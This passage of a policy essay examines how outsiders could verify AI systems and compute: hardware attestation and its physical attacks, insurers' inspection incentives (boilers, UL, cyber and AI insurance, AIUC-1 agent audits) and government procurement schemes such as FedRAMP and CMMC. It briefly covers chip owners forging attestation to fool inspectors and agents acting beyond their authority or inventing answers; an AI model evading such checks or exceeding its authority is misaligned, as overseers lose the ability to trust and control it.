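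Neither paper includes measurements of training across many servers. The B200 study covers a single machine, and according to it, protected transfers between machines will probably be harder. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts all the links among 72 GPUs in one rack, as VentureBeat reports, but a large training cluster has far more GPUs.

### When the machine's owner is the suspect

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that broke the leading designs. Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, don't promise that their products will stop such attacks. That may be acceptable for the hospital, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its staff were caught attaching equipment to customers' servers.

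A smuggler or a government that wants to deceive an inspector is in a much better position to attack. It can work on its own chips in its own laboratory for months and destroy as many as it likes, and nobody there has a reason to report it.

The owner also has more chances to succeed. A thief who wants the hospital's records has to break into the particular server that holds them. An owner who wants to forge reports can use the key from any chip that the inspector would accept. Suppose that each attempt to extract a key has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The thief with one server to attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. An owner with 500 chips to spare gets at least one key with probability

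1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

An inspector can limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping a register of where each chip should be and what it can do. Anyone using one key to vouch for a whole data centre would then look suspicious. Apple's requirement for keys from two vendors would also help, if the same attack doesn't work on both. But Apple's sealed servers and outside observers only work if the data centre's owner lets people in. Google agreed to this because it wanted Apple's business, and a state might agree as part of a treaty, but a smuggler has no reason to.

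Confidential computing produces evidence only about jobs that someone chooses to run in the protected area, so an owner who can't forge reports could still do forbidden work on undeclared machines.

Confidential computing could sometimes make oversight harder. A government may want a cloud company to notice when a customer trains a dangerous model, but confidential computing is designed to stop the company from looking. Confidential mode also turns off Nvidia's detailed profiling tools so that secrets can't leak through them. The company would still know who its customer is and how much power the chips use, but it would need the customer's cooperation to learn much more.

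### Selling verifiability as security

Aarne (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that builders of AI data centres should treat the ability to prove things to outsiders as a separate security goal. He proposes extending attestation from single chips to the whole building and adding tamper-evident cameras and door controls whose records outsiders can check. An AI company could then show a regulator at any time that it meets its security requirements. The same equipment might eventually show another country that a model runs with certain safeguards, without revealing the weights.

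Private Cloud Compute shows that part of this is possible without a government order. Apple and Google combined chips from several vendors with hardware records and open software, and Apple backs its own servers with physical inspection. But this seems to take a lot of effort. Apple had worked on the problem for years and controlled the phones that connect to the servers, while a typical neocloud has neither advantage.

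A harder problem for Aarne's argument is that most of the commercial value comes from secrecy. Once the hospital's records are protected, it gains nothing from cameras that let a foreign inspector watch the building. Some operators will see such cameras as a new security risk. Customers who deploy models abroad or must satisfy a strict regulator have more reason to pay for the rest of the system, but they are a smaller market. Aarne accepts that the technology still needs research and, above all, precise standards, because nobody can require or agree on something undefined. Private buyers can pay for many of the parts, but they have less reason to pay for a standard that their competitors can also use.

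It also matters whether buyers examine the evidence or only ask for the feature. Apple's phones check every server before they send data, and a properly configured key broker does the same for a business. In both cases a failed check stops the work, so the operator has to keep its firmware and measurements in order. But a company that only needs to satisfy its auditors could rent a confidential server, record that it did, and never look at an attestation report. The Defense Department's rule on TPMs, which required only that agencies buy the chip, led to a similar result. I expect unread reports to be common among companies that buy confidential computing for compliance, and less common among model owners, who lose their weights if they get it wrong. Sellers could settle much of the question by publishing how often their customers' key brokers request a report and how often they withhold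 a key.

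## Insurers as buyers of inspection

An insurer has a better reason than most companies to read an attestation report, because it pays if something goes wrong. For example, an insurer that covers a data breach on a confidential server may face a claim if the server's protected mode was off.

An insurer will pay for a check only if it bears the loss itself, as US shops began to do after the chip-card liability shift. It must also be able to estimate how much the check reduces its claims, and to refuse cover or charge more when a customer fails the check.

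### When an inspection pays for itself

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of an accident that costs $1 million. Before overheads and profit, the insurer must charge each factory $20,000 a year to cover claims. An annual inspection costs $3,000 and halves the chance of an accident. The insurer then expects to pay $10,000 in claims and $3,000 for the inspection per factory, so it can cut the premium to $13,000 and still break even.

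The insurer can also find out whether the inspections work. Over five years it would expect about 100 accidents without inspections and about 50 with them, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

An insurer can profit from inspecting factories even if the inspections prevent no accidents, because it can use the results to offer safer factories a lower price. Suppose that an accident costs $1 million, and that half the factories have a 1 per cent chance of one each year and half have a 3 per cent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges them all $20,000. A rival could inspect them and offer to insure the safer half for $13,000. The first insurer would be left with factories that cost it an average of $30,000 each, and would have to raise its price. The owners of the dangerous factories would then have a reason to make repairs.

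Now suppose that an insurer covers 100 AI companies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Inspecting one company costs $200,000 and again halves its chance. This reduces the expected loss from that company by $500,000 a year, so the inspection is worth its price to anyone who bears the whole loss. But no ordinary policy covers $10 billion. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected claims from that company fall by only $2,500 a year.

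| | Factory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly chance without inspection | 2% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance with inspection | 1% | 0.005% |
| Cost of inspection | $3,000 | $200,000 |
| Fall in the expected loss | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Fall in expected claims under a $50 million limit | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Accidents expected among all customers in five years, uninspected | 100 | 0.05 |

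The insurer would also have almost no data. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent if nobody inspects the companies and 95 per cent if somebody does, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that inspections work. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a decade without a disaster would still be 37 per cent. The insurer couldn't tell which risk to charge for, and a rival that assumed a lower risk could undercut it for years before either was proved wrong.

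### Boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers were much like the factories in the first example. In 1854 a boiler exploded at a railway car works in Hartford, Connecticut, and killed 21 people. Many people then regarded such explosions as acts of God, but a group of local engineers and businessmen thought most came from poor design, materials and upkeep, which a trained inspector could find. In 1866 members of the group founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). A boiler users' association in Manchester, England, had already begun inspecting its members' boilers.

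HSB inspected boilers when it insured them and regularly afterward. For much of its history it spent more on inspection and engineering than on claims. No general law required factory owners to buy its policies, but many bought them because an explosion could destroy the business and the inspector's advice was useful in itself. According to the company, its inspectors were examining more than 100,000 boilers a year by the 1890s.

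Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. A commonly quoted figure is 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, so HSB's growth did not end them. But the number of boilers was also growing quickly, and the total doesn't separate insured boilers from the rest. Even a lower accident rate among HSB's customers would be weak evidence of an effect, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance.

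Laws eventually imposed safety rules on boiler owners whom insurers had not persuaded. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state set up a board to write compulsory boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, and states gradually adopted it. Many states accept inspections by qualified insurance inspectors, so the law gave owners another reason to deal with companies like HSB. Explosions eventually became rare, but better steel and the switch from steam engines to electric motors must also have helped.

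Fire insurers had a similar problem with electricity. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for them at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. In 1894 he opened a testing laboratory with insurers' money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. It tested whether products such as wires, switches and fire doors met a written standard, and manufacturers could put its label on those that passed.

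Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying fees, which created the same conflict of interest that Common Criteria laboratories have. But UL began as a laboratory for insurers, who would have lost money if it had passed dangerous products. It also sent inspectors to the factories to check that the goods still matched the tested sample.

An insurer, a shop and a city building inspector could all rely on the label from a single UL test. Cities and states adopted the National Electrical Code, which insurers had helped create in 1897. Federal workplace rules later required a recognised laboratory's approval for much electrical equipment. By the 2010s manufacturers were putting more than 20 billion UL marks on products each year. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many fires the testing prevented, because building rules, smoke alarms and smoking habits changed during the same period.

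Boilers and electrical goods are favourable cases for inspection because accidents were frequent enough to study and inspectors could often see their causes. Insurers created the first demand for inspection in both, but adoption became nearly universal only with the help of law.

### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

Insurers began selling cover for hacking and data breaches in the late 1990s. Demand grew after 2003, when California began requiring companies to tell people if their data had been stolen, because notifying thousands of customers was expensive. Many people hoped that insurers would do for computer security what HSB had done for boilers.

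For years, most insurers gave customers a questionnaire and did little to check the answers. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers calculated premiums from detailed security questions, but others relied mostly on the customer's size and industry. Some also looked at what their competitors charged.

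Price competition made stricter checks risky for insurers. A small company that expected to pay a few thousand dollars for cover would not accept a week of auditors if another insurer wanted only a form. Claims were still low enough for insurers to profit without inspections, so an insurer that required them would have lost customers and saved little.

This changed when ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand payment, became much more expensive around 2020. The rating agency Fitch calculated that claims and related legal costs on standalone US cyber policies reached 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, compared with an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. The insurance broker Marsh reported that US cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130 per cent higher than a year earlier.

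Insurers also began to refuse customers who did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The requirement was easy to state, and a company that needed cover had few other insurers to turn to. Some insurers scanned customers' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, which costs little and needs no site visit.

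But insurers couldn't see from outside whether a company used multi-factor authentication on every internal server, so they still had to rely largely on the customer's word. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access, but Travelers said the authentication protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. The threat of losing coverage gives customers a reason to answer honestly, but Travelers discovered the gap only after the attack.

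Researchers have found little evidence that cyber insurance has made companies safer. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) examined how insurers assess customers, require safeguards and help after an attack. They saw competition as a major limit on what insurers could demand, and found that insurers have more influence after an incident, when they can choose the lawyers and technical investigators. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) reached a similarly disappointing conclusion in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI.

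Both papers appeared before the stricter demands had taken full effect. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared customers' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all important accounts and data were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and those that systematically removed unsafe settings from their systems were nearly six times less likely. So multi-factor authentication, the safeguard insurers demanded most insistently, was probably useful but was not the best predictor. Careful companies tend to adopt several safeguards at once, though, so neither figure isolates the effect of one safeguard or of insurance.

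Insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have. In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed people who respond to attacks and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write formal reports, because the victim's opponents might obtain them in court. This protected the victim but deprived insurers of the evidence they needed to work out which safeguards prevent losses.

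Cyber insurance prices began to fall again in 2023, and insurers went back to competing for customers. Multi-factor authentication remained a common requirement, perhaps because most customers had already installed it. The ransomware years show that insurers can quickly get customers to adopt one simple safeguard when losses are high and cover is scarce, but not that insurers will pay to verify anything more complicated.

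### Exclusions instead of inspections

Most insurers have so far either limited their cover for AI or not mentioned AI in their policies. Ordinary business policies long covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, which insurers had also never priced. Insurers responded to silent cyber with exclusions, and a large market in separate cyber policies followed.

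The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes a narrower version that removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, such as libel.

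Even minor use of AI could trigger the exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by 31 July, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were in force. Each record is a regulatory filing, so the count doesn't show how many customers' policies carry an exclusion. One insurer that files in many states can account for dozens of records, and it may not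 attach the form to every policy it sells there.

This probably explains why other reports describe a market that has hardly changed. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI and that no clear standard had emerged. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked their cover.

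Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh is paid to find cover for clients, so it has an interest in narrow exclusions. But his warning is plausible, since almost any business activity may soon involve some AI.

An AI exclusion does not by itself create demand for verification. The insurer asks only whether AI contributed to the loss, so a company that tests its AI every week loses the same cover as one that never does. Verification becomes useful when a customer tries to buy the cover back and a new insurer wants to know what risk it is taking on.

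That second market is still small. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover. Rosanes reports no such replacement for AI among "admitted" products, which are policies sold by state-licensed insurers on terms the state regulates. Specialists sell AI cover outside that system. Agent Insured, a website that follows the market, lists Armilla, Munich Re and insurers at Lloyd's of London for large companies, and Testudo for mid-sized ones. In April 2026 it listed HSB, now part of Munich Re, as the only insurer with a product designed for small businesses.

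Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI systems since 2018. Its specialists examine how often a model makes mistakes, and the policy pays if the model later does worse than agreed. This is similar to the factory example, because a model that makes thousands of decisions a day soon produces enough data for an insurer to price its errors.

### AIUC-1 and the insured AI agent

The closest AI equivalent to HSB's model is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up led by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC certifies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and offers insurance against their failures. At launch, it tied the cost and availability of cover directly to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

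AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, had 51 active requirements in the July 2026 release, some of them optional. They cover problems such as leaks of personal data, invented answers, harmful advice and actions outside the agent's authority. AIUC described the process that month in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

| What someone checks | Who checks it | How often |
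|---|---|---|
| Policies, technical settings and records | An accredited outside auditor | Yearly |
| Responses to attacks, invented answers, harmful output and misuse of tools | AIUC | At least every three months |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Mainly the developer of the underlying model, whose test results count as evidence | No interval stated |
| Where the processing takes place | The certified company, in its own documents | "Regularly" |

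After reviewing the results, AIUC decides whether to issue a certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an auditor, says that auditors must look at the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. KPMG (2026) reports a lower figure, more than 900 technical tests for its own agent, but it may be counting differently. Either way, this is far more inspection than most cyber insurers did before 2020.

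Company announcements and press reports name at least eight certified firms, and the true number is probably higher. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, passed an audit by Schellman in May. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Lovable, which makes a coding agent, had been certified. KPMG was certified the same month and listed Fin, Harvey and Cursor as other certified companies. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) adds BlackLine, an accounting software company, in November.

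The number of insured firms is less clear. ElevenLabs obtained cover after its certification, and Lovable's certificate came with underwriting from Lloyd's. The other companies may have bought cover too, but a certificate does not prove it. AIUC has not published policy or claim counts that would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

Many of these firms may value a certificate mainly because it helps them sell, with insurance as an extra. Lovable aimed its announcement at corporate purchasing departments, which want proof before they let an outside agent into their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, now lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in the public register where customers compare suppliers' security. In October the American accountants' institute also teamed up with AIUC on certification, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA, AIUC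 Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). If a certificate helps a firm win one large contract, it pays for itself whatever happens to the insurance premium.

A customer who wants a certificate and an insurer who fears a claim want different things from an auditor. The customer may be satisfied with any mark its own managers will accept. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and offers the insurance, so it earns money each time a company passes. Having to pay claims on bad agents should make AIUC more careful, as it did HSB. But insurers at Lloyd's and elsewhere back the policies, and AIUC has not said how much of a loss it would bear itself. If its share is small, it is in a position closer to the Common Criteria laboratories'.

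AIUC has acknowledged some of these limits. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside audits and that relying on a few auditors could produce "correlated false confidence". It also advised banks not to treat a supplier's certificate as proof that an agent is safe in their own systems.

### Could insurers set AI safety standards?

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders argue that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. An insurer sees failures at many companies, so it can learn which safeguards work and add them to the standard. It can then reward companies that adopt them. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "insurers can often enforce that you do take certain steps". AIUC updates its standard every quarter, whereas a legislature may need years to change a law.

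This could work well for common, moderate losses. If a customer service agent promises refunds that its owner never authorised, the owner will notice, the cost will be clear and similar cases will soon follow. An insurer could compare agents that need human approval for large refunds with agents that don't, much as HSB could compare boilers.

Unclear liability makes even this case harder. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank, the company that sold the agent and the developer of the underlying model might each blame the others, and courts have settled few such disputes. Some companies will buy insurance because they fear unpredictable verdicts. But a developer that expects its contracts to pass the cost to others has little reason to buy cover or accept an inspection. Legislators could change this by making one party liable and requiring it to carry insurance.

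Correlated losses are a problem for the insurer even if liability is clear. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, which turns one error into thousands of claims. One error can also cause losses at many companies that use the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 20 a year and will very rarely see more than 35, so $35 million is nearly always enough. If the losses all come from one faulty update that hits every customer at once, the insurer pays nothing in 98 per cent of years and $1 billion in the other 2 per cent. The average cost is $20 million a year in both cases, but in the second case the insurer needs almost thirty times as much in reserve.

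Inspecting each customer would do little to reduce that risk, because the fault is in the shared model. The insurer would have to inspect the model's developer, which may not be its customer. AIUC-1 instead accepts the developer's own test results on the most dangerous kinds of misuse. AIUC has asked financial regulators to track how many institutions depend on the same model, which would at least help insurers limit how many of those institutions they cover.

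Insurers have the least to offer against catastrophes. AIUC said at its launch that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is useful when a customer service agent fails, but it is only 0.5% of the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example. Unlimited liability can't fully solve the problem either. A developer with $5 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the victims would bear most of the loss even if a court held the developer responsible for all of it.

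Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1957 private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government money and capped the operators' total liability. Private insurers still had a reason to inspect the plants, but the public carried most of the risk of a very large accident. A similar arrangement for AI would give the government a financial reason to demand evidence from developers. An insurer's inspectors might collect some of that evidence, but private premiums alone would not pay for enough inspection.

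### No known insurer asks for hardware attestation

As of December 2026, no insurer has publicly made hardware attestation a condition of AI cover, and AIUC-1 does not require it. The closest items in AIUC-1 are suggestions, such as using signed files to detect changes to a model or keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. AIUC-1 also requires companies only to document the regions where their AI runs, so it creates no demand for ping-based location verification.

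This makes sense for insurers because the claims they expect come mostly from what an agent does, and a signed hash of its software can't show whether it will invent a refund policy. Testing the agent gives them much more information for their money.

Attestation could still help with a weakness in those tests. A certificate covers the version that AIUC tested, but the company may change the model, instructions or tools the following week. AIUC recommends a new assessment after a significant change. A signed report could show an insurer whether the company is still running the tested version. However, many agents use a model on another company's servers, so that company would have to provide part of the evidence.

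Insurance against stolen secrets is a more promising first use. If a hospital's insurer pays for leaked patient records, it could offer a discount when a key broker releases the records only to servers that pass attestation. Suppose this reduces expected claims by $5,000 a year. A 3 per cent slowdown costs about $788 a year for each rented GPU, so the insurer could fully compensate the hospital for up to six GPUs. A hospital that needs sixty would have to value the privacy enough to cover the remaining cost itself. These figures are illustrative, and insurers don't yet have the claims data to calculate real ones.

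Theft insurers might also pay for location checks, but only to reduce thefts from chip owners. At the highest cost estimate of $125 per chip per year, checking a $37,500 chip breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of an insured theft by a third of a percentage point. An owner who secretly sells chips to a smuggler makes no claim, so the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to look for those chips.

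## Government purchasing of AI systems

Public agencies have more reason than insurers to demand evidence before anything goes wrong. An insurer can put a price on a stolen hospital record, but compensation cannot make a leaked military secret safe again. The US government already makes suppliers prove their security through two large schemes, FedRAMP for cloud services and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence suppliers.

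### FedRAMP and the price of one approval

FedRAMP began in 2011 and is meant to let every agency rely on one thorough security check of a cloud service. Traditionally, a cloud company described how its service met a long list of federal security controls, hired an accredited assessor to test it, and found an agency willing to sponsor it. Other agencies could then reuse the results. Congress's audit office reported in 2024 that companies' estimates of the cost of going through this process ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

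The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) counted just over 350 approved services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. By late 2024, final approval alone took one to two years, and a new service would likely need two to three years for the whole process.

Approvals then rose from 49 in fiscal year 2024 (MeriTalk, 2025) to 144 in fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports an official estimate that an approval now took about five weeks, which seems to cover the government's review but not the company's preparation. The programme had moved nearly all its staff to the backlog. Some of the extra speed came from checking less, because the programme had stopped trying to eliminate every risk in the final review and instead checked that agencies had the information to decide for themselves.

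Reuse of assessments works fairly well between agencies but badly outside government. In fiscal year 2025, agencies issued 350 approvals that relied on an existing assessment, more than twice the number of new ones. But FedRAMP admits that its requirements "effectively forced" companies to build separate government versions of their services, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it approved in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these separate versions.

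A reform called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, is supposed to fix this. It replaces much of the paperwork with automated tests of a service's security settings, and a company no longer needs a sponsor. The second trial admitted selected groups, including AI services, and FedRAMP initially approved 8 of the 14 submissions. The new route opened to the public in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. According to the consultancy Winvale, FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the old rules after 11 June 2027.

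The new process is closer to attestation because software collects the evidence and can repeat the test every day. But the evidence comes from the company's own systems, and no hardware key prevents a dishonest company from editing it. The reform has also not yet linked government checks to commercial ones. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that no participant in the first trial wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2, a common commercial audit.

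Agencies do not always use the evidence they can get. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that auditors had told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services. A month later, Veterans Affairs clarified that a company could win a cloud contract without already having a FedRAMP certificate, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). That makes bidding easier for newcomers but gives companies less reason to get certified early.

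### CMMC and suppliers who grade themselves

Since the end of 2017, defence suppliers that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet the 110 requirements of a NIST standard, SP 800-171. They grade themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the score to the Defense Department.

Some of the scores were far too high. In October 2021 LOGZONE, a logistics contractor, gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). According to the Department of Justice, MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021 and learned from a consultant 18 months later that the correct score was −142. Investigators chose to pursue these cases, so they don't show how common false scores are.

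The main deterrent is the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance. A whistleblower can receive up to 30 per cent of the recovery. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, totaling more than $52 million.

That is a weak threat for the typical supplier. PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* puts the number of defence suppliers at about 80,000, and the department expected 37 per cent of them, or roughly 30,000, to handle information that requires the full standard. Suppose all nine settlements had involved those suppliers. The average penalty per supplier would then be

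$52 million / 30,000 ≈ $1,700 a year.

Assuming for illustration that one supplier in ten misreports its score, each supplier that does so faces an expected penalty of about $17,000 a year. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm $388,600 even when it assesses itself. A supplier that cared only about money might well take the risk, although a fraud case also brings legal bills and the supplier may lose future contracts.

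CMMC was supposed to solve this with outside assessors. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected 35 per cent of suppliers to need an outside assessment and only 2 per cent to qualify for self-assessment at the same level. The first phase, which relied mostly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general condition of contracts a year later.

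On 13 July 2026, four months before that date, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase. It also told officials to remove outside assessments from existing contracts. The department blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) cites the Small Business Administration's estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm up to $593,800.

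Most of that money doesn't go to the assessor. The estimate is about $205,000 higher than the one for self-assessing firms, a difference equal to a third of the total. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts the assessment itself at only $30,000 to $50,000. When the department asked for comments, suppliers frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing Federal News Network. The suspension therefore removed the independent check but left most of the cost in place. More than half of respondents supported it anyway, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

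The suspension hurt the companies that had invested early. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, says that about 2,000 suppliers had obtained certificates, or about 7 per cent of the 28,000 that the department expected to need one, and that more than 110 firms had qualified to assess them. The certified suppliers may still benefit, since a task force has discussed a narrower restart of the second phase, but it had decided nothing by the end of October. As with CMMC, a company that invests in AI verification because an agency promises to require it could lose out if the agency suspends the requirement.

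### What AI purchasing rules ask for

The White House budget office sets the general rules for US agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely determines whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. If an agency can't examine the model directly, it may send test questions or let the supplier run the test and report the results. When the supplier runs the test, the agency has to trust that the model tested is the one delivered, which attestation could help to check.

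A companion memorandum on contracts, M-25-22, tells agencies to protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and write monitoring into the terms. In December 2025 the budget office added M-26-04, which requires large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers have to provide documents such as a summary of the model and an acceptable-use policy, and agencies should avoid demanding secrets such as the model's weights.

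Congress came closer to requiring technical proof in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 requires the defence department to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering theft, tampering and poisoned training data, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The requirements are supposed to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, but CMMC's outside assessments are suspended, so it is unclear who would check that suppliers comply.

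In the European Union, a group of procurement specialists supported by the Commission publishes voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers. The March 2025 version has a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full set follows the EU's AI Act. It requires risk management, technical documentation, logs and accuracy, and gives the buyer a right to audit. The Act lets most suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone its main duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

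The United Kingdom asks for less. Procurement note PPN 017, from February 2025, gives departments optional questions to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver the service. Central departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in important decisions.

| Rule | Documents | Tests | Signed proof from hardware | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
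| M-25-21 (US) | Impact assessment | Before use, then monitoring | No | The agency |
| M-25-22 (US) | Contract terms and records | Continuing, set by contract | No | The agency |
| M-26-04 (US) | Model summary and use policy | Possible, set by contract | No | The agency |
| Section 1513 (US defence) | Security plans | Not settled | Possible, not required by the act | Not settled |
| Model clauses (EU) | Extensive for high-risk AI | Accuracy and security | No | The buyer or its auditor |
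| PPN 017 (UK) | Answers from bidders | No | No | The department |

The agency that wants the system does most of the checking. Its staff may know the work well, but few purchasing offices can tell whether a supplier has swapped one model for another. The staff also want the project to go ahead, so they judge disappointing test results leniently.

### A small share of sales

Government is a minor customer for the companies that make the leading models. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it could bring in at most about $100 million a year. That is about 0.7 per cent of the company's sales, which were running at $14 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic also sold to other agencies, but its commercial sales have grown quickly since that February.

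Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for AI systems. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1 per agency, and Perplexity later charged 25 cents. The revenue from such a contract can't cover a FedRAMP certificate, let alone new verification hardware. The companies presumably hope for larger sales later, so agencies have more influence than their current spending suggests.

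Governments matter more to chipmakers. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion that fiscal year from "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects that countries build for their own use. That is about 9 per cent of the $216 billion in revenue it later reported for the year. But the figure covers many countries and includes private companies in state-backed projects, so no single buyer controls all of that spending. These buyers may also want different evidence than a US regulator would. A government in Europe or the Gulf would mainly want proof that its American chips contain no back door.

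How far a government requirement spreads depends on whether companies sell everyone the same product or build a separate one for government. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in June with Claude Gov for national security agencies. Microsoft runs separate cloud services for government customers and their contractors. The Cyber AB uses one of them and calls it "extremely expensive". A check built only for government versions is the 0.05 case or worse in the earlier model, because a bank using the ordinary product doesn't benefit from it.

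Attestation is easier to share between government and commercial customers because the same Nvidia chips run services for both. If a chipmaker fixes its measurements for the Navy, its other customers can use the fix too. FIPS 140 spread in a similar way, through cryptographic modules that suited both agencies and banks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large buyer can also use its power to demand things other than verification. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense for classified work, on condition that the department would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products by the department and by military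 contractors.

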